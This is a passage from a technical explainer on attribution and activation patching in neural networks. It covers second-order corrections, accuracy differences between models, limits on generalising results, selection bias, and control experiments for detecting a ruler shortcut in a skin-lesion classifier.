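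The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate. Suppose the score is the square of an activation, which is 1 in the target run and 3 in the source run. Exact patching raises the score from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Attribution patching can also miss a cue completely if the score has levelled off, as with the clear ruler in the earlier heat-map example.

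Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second term that accounts for the changing gradient:

corrected effect = δ · ∇<sub>h</sub>s + ½ δ<sup>T</sup>Hδ

Here δ is h<sub>source</sub> − h<sub>target</sub>, and H contains the second derivatives of the score, which describe how the gradient changes. In the example, the new term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which corrects the estimate to 8. H has to account for all the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron made the estimates worse.

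For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and apply the correction at each. The table shows the average error for the five parts with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Language model and task | No correction | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
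| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked well in the first two cases but did little to improve factual recall. In Pythia, the change was so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning sign. In Pythia, flagging every estimate with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only about a third of those were wrong by that much. The correction is meant to reproduce exact patching, so it has the same problems, such as interactions and unnatural states.

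The accuracy of attribution patching can differ greatly between networks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions given to two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions, then compared attribution patching with exact patching in selected layers. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π<sub>0.5</sub>, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. When directions such as "left" and "right" were reversed, attribution patching gave small positive effects in several layers of π<sub>0.5</sub>, while exact patching gave clearly negative ones. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they weren't the whole problem. The models differ in many ways, and the study doesn't establish which difference is responsible.

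Image classifiers can have the same problem, as Żukowska and colleagues found with the simplest gradient-based circuit search. Before relying on attribution patching in a new classifier, a researcher should compare it with exact patching on a sample of parts. The sample should include some parts with low estimates, because checking only the highest estimates would not reveal important parts that the method missed.

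### How far a result generalises

Even when a patch is accurate, its result applies only to the images, comparison and output measure used in the experiment. Suppose a ruler raises the "malignant" score by 2 in photographs of pale skin and lowers it by 2 in photographs of dark skin. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, although the network relies on the ruler in every image. Reporting the spread of effects and the results for relevant groups would reveal this reliance.

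The number of images limits what a negative result can establish. If a ruler has no effect in any of 25 randomly chosen photographs, it could still affect up to about 11% of all such photographs, at 95% confidence. With 300 photographs, the limit falls to about 1%. These limits apply only to photographs like those in the sample, not to those from another clinic with different rulers. A negative result from patching a region also doesn't rule out an artefact spread across the image.

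The choice of output measure can make the same patch look important or trivial. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction removed nearly half of the score difference but changed few answers. Wu and colleagues point out that a tiny change can also produce a percentage this large if the original difference was small. The normalised patch effect has the same weakness. Reporting the raw score change, the normalised effect and the number of changed answers together avoids this confusion.

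Picking the largest of many measured effects also biases the estimate upward. Suppose none of 144 attention heads has any effect, but random variation between images gives each measurement a standard error of 0.1. The largest measurement will still be about 0.26 on average. The same problem arises when a researcher chooses the best layer or learns a direction. Żukowska and colleagues found that repeating a circuit search on new samples can also produce a different circuit.

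### Controls and what they rule out

Control experiments can test many of these alternative explanations. For a suspected ruler shortcut, the main ones are:

| Control | Expected result if the ruler matters | What the control helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and patch a random region of the same size | Much smaller effect | Any edit or patch of that size changes the score |
| Replace the ruler's activations with those of another ruler | Little change | Replacing activations there disrupts the network, whatever they contain |
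| Repeat the chosen patch on held-out images | Similar effect | The researcher selected a chance result or fitted a direction to a few images |
| Compare networks trained with and without a planted ruler shortcut | Large effect only in the network with the shortcut | The method reports reliance even when there is none |

A result can easily pass the random-region control by accident. If two photographs differ only in the ruler, their early-layer activations are almost identical everywhere else, so patching a random region in those layers can't change the output much. A fairer control also edits the random region, for example with the random inpainting that Nauta and colleagues used, and patches the resulting difference.

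Patching in activations from a different ruler shows how much the patching itself lowers the score. In the earlier example, patching out the ruler at an early layer lowered the score from 3.0 to 0.75. If the different ruler lowered it to 1.0, most of the original drop would have come from disrupting the image tokens, and the original result would be poor evidence of a shortcut. The second ruler should be similar in size, colour and position, since the network may respond to these too.

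Held-out images are useful only if the researcher chooses the layer, heads, direction and output measure before looking at them. Images from the same clinic can show that a finding was due to chance, and images from another clinic also test whether it holds more widely. If the effect disappears at the second clinic, the original finding may still be correct for the first.

Planted shortcuts provide the strongest check on the method because the experimenter knows which network should rely on the cue. However, if the network without the shortcut has never seen a ruler, it may react to one just because rulers are unfamiliar, as Nauta and colleagues' retrained network seemed to do with coloured charts. Showing that network rulers equally often beside benign and malignant moles avoids this problem. The experimenter should then remove the ruler from the images to confirm that only the network with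 the planted shortcut relies on it.

A method that passes this test can still fail on a hospital's own classifier. Planted cues are usually simple and easy to separate from the disease, but a real classifier may combine a ruler with the lighting, the camera and the lesion. Varying the strength of the planted shortcut and adding a second, redundant cue would make the test more realistic. Varying the strength would also show how weak a shortcut has to be before patching no longer detects it.
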